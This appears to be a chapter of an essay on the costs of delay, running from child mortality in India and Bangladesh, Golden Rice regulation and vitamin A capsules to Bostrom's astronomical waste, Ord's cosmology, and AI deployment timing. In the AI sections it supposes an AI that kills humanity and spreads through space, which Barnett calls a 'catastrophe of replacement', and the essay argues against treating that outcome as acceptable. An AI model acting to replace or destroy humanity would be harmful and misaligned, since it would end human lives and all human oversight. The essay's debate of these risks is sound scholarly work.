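If income explains only part of child survival, a government can work on the other causes while it debates economic policy. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen made this case in Outlook India's *Putting Growth In Its Place* (2011). Their best example is Bangladesh, where income per person fell further behind India's as health overtook it. India's income per person was 60 per cent higher than Bangladesh's in 1990 and 98 per cent higher by 2010. Over roughly the same period, child mortality in Bangladesh went from 24 per cent above India's to 24 per cent below it. Life expectancy in India was four years higher than in Bangladesh in 1990, but three years lower by 2008. Griffith University's *Comparing development indicators* repeated the comparison with figures for 2016, and it still held.

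Bhalotra's elasticity of −0.6 implies that India's child mortality would have been about 26 per cent lower if the country had been two-thirds richer, as in Aiyar's scenario. Matching the rate in Bangladesh, a country with half India's income, would have reduced it by almost as much, 24 per cent.

Indian states differ in the same way. Between 1970 and 1998, about 5 per cent of children died before the age of five in Kerala and 17 per cent in Uttar Pradesh. Drèze and Sen point out that the three states with the best social indicators, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Himachal Pradesh, all provide basic services to everyone instead of targeting the poor. Tamil Nadu was the first to give free lunches to all primary schoolchildren, and its health centres treat people free of charge. *States of the nation*, a Times Higher Education review of another of their books, reports that health and literacy improved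 little in Uttar Pradesh even though the real incomes of the poor had risen.

Public health spending might have been an alternative to earlier reform, and India could have afforded more of it. When Drèze and Sen wrote, the Indian government spent about 1.4 per cent of GDP on health and the Chinese government about 2.3 per cent. Income per person in India was growing by almost 5 per cent a year, so matching China's share would have delayed growth in other spending by about ten weeks. But money alone may not have been enough. Bhalotra found that state health spending reduced child deaths only where it was already high, and only in four of the fifteen states. Bangladesh's government spent little on health, and much of the country's progress came from cheap measures that fieldworkers took from door to door, such as contraceptives and lessons in treating diarrhoea with a homemade solution of sugar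 and salt.

Growth and public services also depend on each other. Growth roughly quadrupled the Indian government's real revenue between 1990 and 2011, and Drèze and Sen wanted the government to spend that money on health and schools. China neglected such services as it freed its economy. Coverage of its rural health insurance scheme fell from 90 per cent of the population in 1976 to 10 per cent in 1983 and stayed there for twenty years, and life expectancy rose much more slowly. India could have made the same mistake if it had reformed in 1971, and Aiyar's method cannot account for that possibility.

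### Golden Rice

The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999, a team led by the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer genetically engineered rice to make it in the grain too, which turns the rice yellow. They intended Golden Rice for children who eat little besides rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, report that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The deficiency also makes infections such as measles more dangerous.

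By 2012, no country had approved Golden Rice for planting. The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman asked how much harm the Indian government would have to fear from the rice to justify the delay. They used a real option model, which assigns a value to being able to decide later with better information.

The model starts with the known benefits and costs. The health benefits for India come to $2.78 billion in present value, using an earlier study's pessimistic assumptions and valuing a year of healthy life at $500. A publicity campaign and continued breeding would cost about $20 million, which leaves a net benefit of $2.76 billion. In the model, the government also fears a further, irreversible cost, such as environmental damage or lost votes. It expects to learn in about ten years whether the fear is justified, and thinks there is an even chance that it is.

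The government can approve the rice now and accept the feared cost, or wait and approve it only if the fear turns out to be groundless. Waiting halves the expected benefit, because half the time the rice is never approved, and discounting for the delay takes away almost another quarter of what is left. Waiting is therefore worth about $1.07 billion. Approving now is better only if the feared cost is below the difference, about $1.7 billion. In general the threshold is

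G* = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h),

where *N* is the net benefit, *μ* the discount rate (about 3 per cent), *q* the probability that the fear is groundless (0.5) and *h* the yearly rate at which the answer arrives (0.1). Since India did not approve the rice, Wesseler and Zilberman inferred that its government must have put the feared cost at $1.7 billion or more, equivalent to $199 million a year for ten years. They took this as a measure of the power of the campaign against the crop.

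The inference works only if the government was considering approval. In the model, a ministry that had no finished variety to approve, or that never got round to the question, would look the same as one that feared very large costs from approval. The $1.7 billion is also not an estimate of any damage the rice might do.

They estimate the harm from delay separately, with a much simpler calculation. They assume Golden Rice would save about 204,000 healthy life-years a year in India, so a ten-year delay meant losing about 2.04 million, or 1.42 million after discounting. These losses include years lived with blindness or illness as well as years lost to early death. Even on these assumptions, the rice would remove only about 9 per cent of the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India. The deficiency kills some 71,600 children there a year, so if deaths fell in the same proportion, the rice would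 save about 6,000 children a year.

### Breeding, regulation and the courts

Wesseler and Zilberman count the delay from 2002, when the project's backers had expected the first commercial varieties. The rice that existed then was a prototype with about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. At the conversion rate a later study measured in adults, eating 150 grams of it a day would have given a toddler roughly a fifth of the vitamin A they need. This would have helped some children with a slight vitamin A deficiency, but it was far below the breeders' goal of a full day's supply. In 2005, scientists at the seed company Syngenta produced a version with about twenty times as much beta-carotene.

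The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), in the Philippines, then had to cross the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. It concentrated on a version called GR2R, but reported in 2014 that GR2R yielded less than local rice. Three years later, Indian plant scientists who had bred GR2R into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, traced the problem to the inserted DNA. It had interrupted one of the plant's own genes, which left the plants stunted and pale, with much smaller harvests. IRRI had by then moved on to another version, GR2E. The researchers Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists had been wrongly blamed for the delay, since the rice was not ready.

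Wesseler and Zilberman did not accept this. In *Golden Rice* (2016), their reply to critics, they still held that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years. They have a point, because strict rules probably slowed the breeding itself. Regulators preferred breeders to remove marker genes for antibiotic resistance, which took years, although Wesseler and Zilberman cite a large body of research that found no danger in these genes. Developers also had to win approval for each version separately, which gave them reason to commit to one early. Cheap field trials of several versions side by side might have exposed the fault in GR2R much sooner. Protesters also hindered the work by destroying a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. Gradualists ought to object to all of this, because their approach depends on being able to take small steps and learn from them.

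It is therefore hard to say how much of the ten-year delay was due to regulation. If a good variety would not have been ready before 2010 under any rules, regulation accounts for two of the ten years, and the undiscounted loss attributable to it falls from about 2 million healthy life-years to about 400,000.

Responsibility for the more recent delay is easier to assign. The Philippines declared GR2E safe to eat in 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Philippine farmers' group, went to court. In April 2023, the Supreme Court allowed their case to proceed under a procedure that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. A year later, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant eggplant, citing conflicting scientific views about their safety. It barred further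 planting until the developers showed that the crops were safe and met all legal requirements. Farmers had already harvested the rice by then, so bad yields were no longer the obstacle. If the rice is as safe as food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had concluded, the court made the same kind of error as a drug regulator who keeps a good medicine off the market.

### Relief by known means

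Opponents of Golden Rice say that children did not need to wait for it. Vitamin A capsules cost a few cents each, and a child needs only two a year. Greenpeace called the rice "neither needed nor necessary" and recommended capsules and staples such as oil or flour fortified with the vitamin. This is one of the best answers gradualists have to the objection that delay harms people. An older technology can usually relieve the suffering that continues while people argue about a new one, and using it doesn't commit anyone to adopting the new one.

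Vitamin A capsules would have been an affordable alternative in India. In *A Golden Rice Opportunity* (2013), a commentary in favor of the crop, Bjørn Lomborg gives the cost of saving one life there as $4,300 with capsules and about $2,700 with fortified food. Saving 6,000 children a year with capsules, about as many as Golden Rice would save under the pessimistic assumptions, would cost about $26 million a year. Lomborg himself thought Golden Rice would be far cheaper still, and that handing out capsules forever was not a lasting solution.

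The capsules may save fewer lives than these prices imply, which would also weaken the case for Golden Rice. In trials from the 1980s and 1990s, vitamin A supplements cut child deaths by about a quarter. A later trial, DEVTA, covered about a million children in 72 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in Uttar Pradesh, and researchers gave capsules to children in half of the blocks. In 2013 they reported that deaths had fallen by only 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Critics suspected that many of the capsules never reached the children. When the DEVTA researchers pooled their results with the earlier trials, the reduction was about 11 per cent. If the true benefit of vitamin A is half what people believed in 2002, most of the estimated loss from delaying any source of it should be halved too.

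A worse problem for gradualists is that governments often fail to supply known remedies. India has had a national programme of vitamin A capsules since 1970, but a survey in 2005–06 found that at most about a quarter of young children had received a dose in the previous six months. Ten years later, about 60 per cent had. Drèze and Sen reported that only around two-thirds of Indian children were getting standard vaccines, such as the one for measles, when China was vaccinating nearly all of its children. Around 2004–05, about half of poor rural households lacked the card meant to entitle them to help. Wesseler and Zilberman use this record against opponents of Golden Rice, arguing that children were still going blind even though capsules and fortified food had been available for many years.

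A real advantage of Golden Rice is that the children whom health workers miss do eat rice, and a farmer who has the seed can save some for the next year. But somebody still has to distribute the seed and persuade farmers to plant it and parents to serve yellow rice. In India, much of that work would fall to the same state governments that had failed to hand out capsules. Where a government does its job, the older method can work quickly. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to about 15 per cent in 2008 without Golden Rice, although it rose again afterwards.

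So whether the gradualist answer succeeds in a particular case depends on what people receive during the delay. Capsules that stay in a warehouse do not reduce the harm from waiting. Anyone who asks to delay a contested change because a substitute would do the job should be willing to pay for the substitute and check that it arrives, and should expect to lose the argument if it does not.

### The people still in extreme poverty

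The World Bank counts 811 million people living on less than $3 a day in 2026, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990, and credits most of the fall to growth in East and South Asia. The UN's *No poverty* (2026) gives 826 million. By either estimate, a one-year delay in a change that would end extreme poverty means more than 800 million additional person-years of it. An extra dollar also does far more for these people than for anyone in a rich country.

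Progress against extreme poverty has slowed. The World Bank projects that the share of people living in it will have fallen from 10.4 per cent in 2024 to 10.0 per cent in 2026. Its figures are uncertain; one new survey from Pakistan added 21 million people to the regional estimate. Mahler (2026) writes in *Extreme Poverty* that the decline is the weakest in decades, and that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and bad government. Mahler warns that another 600 million people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if those countries stay on their present course.

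Faster growth and known remedies will not easily reach people in such places. Firms do not build factories in a war zone, and health workers cannot make their rounds there twice a year. A new technology that needs little from the state, such as a seed that farmers can save and share, could help. One that depends on clinics, roads and honest officials would arrive late there even if nobody in rich countries had asked for a delay.

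## Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the cosmic cost of delay

The losses discussed so far fell on people who were alive at the time or who would have been born whatever anyone decided. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to count the people who could live around other stars if humanity spread into space, but who will never exist if it gets there late. He argued that safety matters far more than speed, even though his figure is so large that it looks like an overwhelming argument for hurrying.

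### From stars to lives

Bostrom started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, and took it to have about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). He left out the rest of the universe because the larger the region, the likelier it is that someone else will have settled parts of it first. He then imagined that a very advanced civilisation builds a planet-sized computer at each star and runs human minds on it as software. A manuscript on such machines put their power at 10⁴² operations a second. For a human brain he used 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he expected a convincing simulated environment to need little more. So the number of minds that could run at the same time is

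10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds.

If each mind lives for a hundred years, that makes 10³⁸ lives a century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

Many people doubt that a computer program could be conscious, so Bostrom also did the calculation for biological humans. He supposed that 10¹⁰ of them, slightly more than now live on Earth, could live around an average star. That gives 10²³ people at a time and, after the same division, about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, which Bostrom described as over ten trillion.

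The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already published a much higher estimate, at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, based on how fast useful energy in the supercluster is running down. Bostrom did not want to rely on it, because no known technology could put all of that energy to use. He added that the exact numbers mattered less than their huge size.

These calculations measure lives that never start, not deaths, and Bostrom had to assume that those lives would be worth living. He also assumed that one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are happy too, and that it counts the same whenever it occurs. He thought many non-utilitarians could accept this, such as those who also value friendship, character or beauty.

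### Ten million years for one percentage point

A total utilitarian takes the impersonal view and ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Other things being equal, they should want to speed up technology more than almost anything else, because colonising space one second sooner would add 10²⁹ lives, which is more than any charity could add.

But humanity may never colonise anything. Suppose that a colonised future would produce *v* lives a year for *T* years, and that humanity has a probability *P* of reaching it. The expected number of lives is *P* × *v* × *T*. Now suppose that a delay of *d* years raises the probability by Δ. The expected number becomes (*P* + Δ) × *v* × (*T* − *d*), and the delay is worthwhile as long as

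*d* < *T* × Δ / (*P* + Δ).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years and a delay raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, it is worth waiting up to 10 million years. If the chance rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the figure is almost 20 million. Bostrom himself says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

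The number of lives per year, *v*, cancels out. A more crowded future makes a second of delay worse, but it makes extinction worse in the same proportion, so the answer is the same whether the future holds 10³⁸ lives a century or ten billion. The answer does depend on how long the future lasts. If it lasts a billion years, a year's delay is worth it if it raises the chance of success by as little as one in a billion. People today can delay colonisation by years or decades at most, but they might change the risk of extinction by much more than one in a billion. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could replace their usual rule with a simpler one, "Minimize existential risk!"

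Bostrom was recommending safety, which does not always mean going slowly. A delay can prolong other dangers, and the risk this adds counts as much as the risk the delay removes.

The rate at which delay trades against risk also depends heavily on giving later lives the same weight as earlier ones. Bostrom wrote that some time discounting would not change his view that the waste is enormous. But at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, each year of delay takes about 1 per cent off the value of everything that follows, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies roughly one year of delay instead of ten million.

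### If only people alive now count

Bostrom acknowledged that his conclusion needs changing for people who hold a person-affecting view, in which extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who are alive. He estimated that if none of those people will live long enough to benefit from space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. He considered this a very large disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first.

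However, some people alive now might live long enough if medicine learns to stop ageing in time. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent, given forecasters' poor record. He acknowledged that extra wealth does little for people who are already comfortable, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less. But advanced technology might turn resources into far longer lives and greater mental powers, whose benefits need not diminish in the same way. Even a small chance of living for billions of subjective years could then outweigh most other things a person might want.

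On these assumptions, someone with a person-affecting view wants humanity to survive and to develop the technology before the people now alive die. These aims can conflict, and Bostrom wrote that the second should lead such a person to emphasise speed.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. If the technology would save everybody still living when it arrives, a year's delay would make about 0.8 per cent of people alive today miss it. For them, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 of a percentage point, nearly eight million times the one-in-a-billion reduction that would satisfy a total utilitarian. Bostrom developed this side of the problem in his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

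### Three galaxies a year

The billion years in Bostrom's calculation is a round number. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) uses cosmology to calculate how much of the universe humanity loses by setting out later. Ord was then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

Space is expanding, and the expansion is getting faster. A ship heading for a distant galaxy therefore has to cross a growing gap, and beyond a certain distance even light that leaves today will never arrive. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. We can see much farther with telescopes, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light reaching us set out long ago, when the gaps were smaller. The chapter on the expanding universe in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the limit at the same redshift as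 Ord does, about 1.8. Most of the galaxies in an image like the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond that limit.

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. Ord estimates that the sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, so about three become unreachable every year. His figures for longer delays imply that the following shares of the galaxies would still be within reach.

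| Delay before setting out | Galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the 55 in our own Local Group |

A civilisation whose ships travel at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as it could at light speed. But the share it loses through delay is about the same at any speed above 2 per cent of light speed.

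Losing three galaxies in a year is a huge loss, but it makes sense to judge it as a fraction of the whole because the things humanity might do with the year would affect the whole of the future. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes ships faster by one part in 5 billion, improves the chance of ever launching them by that much, or makes life slightly better in every galaxy they reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already rejected a "grand strategy of haste" for this reason. If nobody made any use of the year, there would be no benefit to offset the loss, however small the fraction.

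On Ord's figures, the reachable universe shrinks by 1 per cent in about 50 million years. If delay lost nothing else, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of at least 50 million years, rather than Bostrom's 10 million.

Delay also wastes starlight, and Bostrom's paper opens with the image of suns heating empty rooms. But Ord calculates that stars will turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light. Matter can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light as it falls into a black hole. A civilisation that learned to collect energy in some such way would lose little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived. Nobody knows whether that is practical, and a civilisation that had to live on starlight would lose more by waiting.

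All these distances depend on the standard cosmological model, in which a constant dark energy drives the expansion. Ord warns that the model isn't settled. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, the limits he describes may not apply.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that a civilisation might gain by waiting for more than a trillion years. They were trying to explain why we see no aliens, and wrote that old civilisations may have already collected the resources they want and may now be dormant until the universe cools.

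Their argument uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant of nature. At half the temperature, the same energy erases twice as many bits. A cleverly designed computer can do most of its work without erasing anything, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

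Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The radiation cools as space expands, until in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will stop falling at roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Energy saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could today. By that reckoning, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could now.

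Sandberg and colleagues expected practical limits to reduce the gain. In some 270 billion years, space will cool to about a hundred-millionth of a degree, and at that temperature quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. They suggested that a civilisation might sensibly start computing then. It would still get about 270 million times as much computation from its energy as it would today.

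Even if Sandberg and colleagues are right, a civilisation has no reason to set out late. In their proposal, it expands early, while the galaxies are still within reach, and waits only to use the resources it has gathered. A civilisation that stayed at home for a billion years would lose a fifth of the reachable galaxies.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the huge gain from waiting rests on a mistake. To erase a bit, a computer has to move disorder from its memory to somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the disorder has to go into the background radiation. If it did, the radiation's temperature would determine how much energy erasure takes. But the universe today has many other places to put the disorder.

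Suppose a civilisation owns a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine can use the heat flowing between them to erase bits, moving the disorder into the cold rock, until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits the civilisation can erase depends on how far the rocks were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of outer space. If it keeps the rocks insulated for a trillion years before starting the engine, it can erase exactly as many bits as if it had started immediately.

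Waiting would help only once the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues concluded that a falling background temperature is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible. They also acknowledged that their model of the cooling universe is crude, and that waiting might have no benefit in a realistic one.

Their objection seems right for a universe like ours, where stars are still hot and space is cold. Gradualists lose little by accepting it. Their case doesn't need a gain of 10³⁰ from waiting, because a year's delay uses only a tiny fraction of the time available.

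### If the end comes sooner too

Bostrom's figure for the loss per second also depends on an assumption about how the future ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord asked what would happen if science, technology, institutions and moral norms all moved one year ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He pointed out that the value of this advance depends on what happens in the final year. Economists usually treat the advance as a lasting benefit, because life is improving and everyone would get each improvement a year earlier.

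In a simple example, a society lasts five years. Its quality of life is 10 in the first year and rises by 10 each year after that. The society can move a year ahead by skipping its first year of development, or fall a year behind by repeating it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 150 |
| A year ahead, end date fixed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | – | 200 |
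| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | – | 140 |
| A year behind, end date fixed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 110 |
| A year behind, end comes a year later | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 160 |

If the end date is fixed, moving ahead a year replaces a year at 10 with a year at 60, so the total rises by 50. If the end moves with progress, the society only misses its first year, and the total falls by 10. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer. A year's delay lowers the total by 40 if the end date is fixed and raises it by 10 if the end moves.

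An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity on a fixed date, however advanced it was. The date would depend on humanity's progress if the end came from a future invention, the exhaustion of resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy and decadence. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. But he says that natural extinction risks are small and that progress appears to be adding larger, human-made ones.

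Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay belongs to the case with a fixed end, because stars burn whether or not anyone is using them. Much of the loss disappears if a civilisation can live on stored matter instead of starlight, because the matter keeps until it is needed. A civilisation that starts a year late can then also finish a year late, and it mainly loses the three galaxies.

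Ord's essay also makes it harder to be for or against progress in general. Even if speeding everything up were bad, speeding up some things, such as better institutions or protection against new dangers, could still be good. Speeding up the remaining kinds of progress would then be even worse than the average, and there might be a case for delaying them. Gradualists who accept this have to say which changes they want to slow and why those changes bring the end closer.

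### If more galaxies do not mean proportionally more value

Bostrom calculates the loss per second of delay and Ord the loss per year, and both treat a thousand settled galaxies as a thousand times better than one. But a future's value may depend partly on its variety, and the billionth settled world may not add much variety. Sandberg and colleagues mention other reasons for doubt. If value depends on contact between the parts of a civilisation, the civilisation gains little by spreading beyond one cluster of galaxies, because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut the clusters off from one another. A civilisation whose wants have an upper limit might also be content not to spread.

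Bostrom had considered the point about variety and replied that his conclusion needs only some significant part of the good to keep adding up as the population grows. Someone who values diversity but also thinks that each happy life matters will still see an enormous loss.

Another reply does not depend on any part of the good adding up. If value levels off as a civilisation grows, delay matters less compared with extinction, because delay loses only the galaxies that would have added the least value, while extinction also loses those that would have added the most. Waiting 50 million years would lose 1 per cent of the galaxies but, if value grows with the logarithm of their number, only about 0.04 per cent of the value.

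A low limit on the value of the whole future helps advocates of speed more, because present lives then carry more weight. Suppose everything yet to come is worth only a thousand times as much as the lives of the eight billion people now alive. If a technology would save all of them, delaying it by a year would lose 62 million lives out of the equivalent of eight trillion. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 130,000. That is a much larger reduction than one in a billion, but still over a thousand times smaller than the one required when only people now alive count.

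### Tiny chances of enormous gains

At 10³⁸ lives a century, a billion years contain 10⁴⁵ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁵ would then save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. Nobody could tell whether a project had such a small effect, so almost anyone could claim it for their own project and demand the money that now goes to fighting malaria. Most people conclude that the reasoning is wrong somewhere, even if they can't say which step to reject. In a short dialogue Bostrom wrote about the problem in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon gets Pascal's wallet by promising him a fantastic reward.

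One answer is to ignore very small probabilities. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do that consistently, but doing so leaves Bostrom's comparison between risk and delay mostly intact. Suppose a total utilitarian ignores any change in risk smaller than one in a million. If the future lasts a billion years, the smallest improvement in safety they count is still worth a thousand years of delay. Bostrom's main example used a full percentage point, and people take chances of that size seriously when they buy insurance or agree to surgery.

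The objection does rule out the argument that the universe is so large that any chance waiting would help, however small, justifies delay. Gradualists who ask for a ten-year delay need a reason to think it would reduce the danger by an amount that someone could at least roughly estimate.

### Can anyone predict a billion years ahead?

Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that effects so far in the future should not count for much. He wants faster AI development because he expects it to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people alive today.

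Barnett observes that experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. Nobody would accept a disastrous war for its predicted benefits over the next billion years. He sees no reason to treat AI differently, and concludes that governments should not impose large, definite harms on living people for benefits that nobody can foresee.

The usual reply is that extinction is an exception because it is permanent, whereas the effects of a housing policy fade or get mixed up with everything else that happens. We can know that no people will be alive in a billion years if humanity dies out this century, without knowing what they would be doing if it survived. It is harder to show that future people's lives would be good, but Bostrom's argument requires only that they be good on average.

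Barnett answers that AI differs from an asteroid because an AI that killed everyone would presumably go on existing, and it might build a civilisation of its own and spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. Eight billion people would die, which he agrees would be terrible, but Earth would still have produced a civilisation that settles the galaxies. He concludes that Bostrom's argument does not apply.

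That depends on what the AI would do with the galaxies. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential, such as a universe full of machines that feel nothing or pursue something worthless. Barnett thinks it is a confusion to suppose that sophisticated AI agents would lack consciousness because they are not biological. He may be right, but a conscious successor could still be miserable or build very little of value. His case for setting the far future aside depends on the prediction that, over billions of years, AI that replaced humanity would do about as well with the universe as humanity would have done.

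Barnett sets aside the far future and weighs the lives of people now alive. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people who could otherwise have been saved might die in those ten years. Both answers fit the rough calculation above, in which each year of delay must cut the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point to be worthwhile. A total utilitarian who thought humanity's future worth more than the future of whatever replaced it would probably accept both delays.

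He also doubts that a delay would reduce the risk much. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to improve the same way. This method, which resembles Popper's, depends on people surviving each failure and learning from it. Investigators can study the wreckage of a crashed aeroplane, but nobody would be left to investigate if an AI killed everyone.

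Barnett's stronger point is that a delay, to be justified, has to change something permanently and not just postpone the same outcome. If humanity would run the same risk in 2040 as in 2030, waiting ten years would not change its chance of survival. Δ would then be zero in Bostrom's formula, which implies that even a total utilitarian should not wait at all.

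## Goods that cannot be phased in: ending a period of acute risk

Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to any danger the new technology would have ended. Gradualists find this cost harder to answer than most others, because a defence against catastrophe may do little good until it is complete.

### Half a defence

Vaccines protected people from smallpox one at a time, but as long as the virus was spreading somewhere, travellers could carry it back to any country. Britain and the United States gave up routine vaccination in the early 1970s, but the rest of the world could stop only after the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. If the campaign had prevented 90 per cent of cases and then ended, many countries would have had to keep vaccinating, paying for the vaccine and accepting the occasional deaths it caused.

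The difference between a partial and a complete defence against extinction grows over time. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving 5,000 years is then under 1 per cent. A partial defence that halves the yearly risk raises that chance to only about 8 per cent, while a complete defence raises it to 100 per cent. Ord uses "existential security" to mean that the risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a forum post, points out that the yearly risk must either keep falling or be extremely low, because even a small constant risk makes catastrophe nearly certain eventually.

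Some dangers can also move to places without a defence. If a small group could build a civilisation-ending weapon in an ordinary laboratory, inspectors in half the world's countries would give little protection, since the group could work in the other half. Bostrom discussed such inventions in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising the paper, quotes his view that it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to set up continuous surveillance of its citizens.

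Writers on existential risk often describe the present as an acute risk period, a stretch of history with unusually high risk that some action or technology might end. The astronomer Carl Sagan called it a "time of perils". If they are right, ending the period would be very valuable, and each year of delay prolongs the danger, which matters even to people who care only about the far future.

### State risk and transition risk

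In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the danger of staying in a situation from the danger of leaving it. The first, state risk, builds up for as long as the situation lasts. The forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect asteroids. The second comes from moving to a new situation, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom called it step risk, and Ord renamed it transition risk in *The Precipice*.

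Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI. If developers spread the same advances over more months, the transition risk stays the same, but people spend more months exposed to the models already in use. During a pause, the transition risk stops but the state risk continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that the state risk can fall during a pause if safety research goes on. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if they use the time to reduce one risk or the other.

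In *The Precipice*, Ord put existential risk from all sources over the next century at 1 in 6. That total includes 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He put natural risks such as asteroids at about 1 in 10,000, arguing that they are probably small because humanity has lived with them for some 200,000 years. These estimates are one philosopher's judgement, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

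Without AI, the risks on Ord's list add up to about 9 per cent over the century, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. That is a reasonable first guess at the state risk of a world that postpones advanced AI. It may be too high for a world that stopped inventing things altogether, because over a third of it comes from unforeseen dangers, many of which would presumably come from new technology.

Bostrom likewise judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, so he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book, records an objection based on the "Great Filter", which is whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If the filter lies in our future, an unknown state risk would be a better candidate for it than AI, because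 an AI that had destroyed its makers could still spread and be seen. But the filter may equally lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life, in which case it is no reason to hurry.

### When to take the risk

Suppose a technology would permanently end the background danger but might itself destroy humanity, and that people can reduce the technology's risk by working on it. In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple model of when to deploy such a technology, with superintelligence as the example. Gan uses the model's condition for deployment to work out when another month of safety research is worth the extra exposure to the background danger.

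If the background risk is *h* a year, the chance of surviving for *T* years is exp(−*hT*). If *r*(*T*) is the chance that a launch in year *T* ends in catastrophe, the chance of coming through both dangers is

*P*(*T*) = exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*(*T*)).

To find the best year, differentiate:

d*P*/d*T* = exp(−*hT*) × [−*r*′(*T*) − *h*(1 − *r*(*T*))].

The term −*r*′ is the amount by which another year of work reduces the transition risk. Waiting helps as long as this is larger than *h*(1 − *r*), the chance that the background danger strikes that year when a launch would have succeeded. If the transition risk falls at a steady proportional rate *g*, then −*r*′ = *gr*, and the best moment comes when

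*gr* = *h*(1 − *r*), or *r* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

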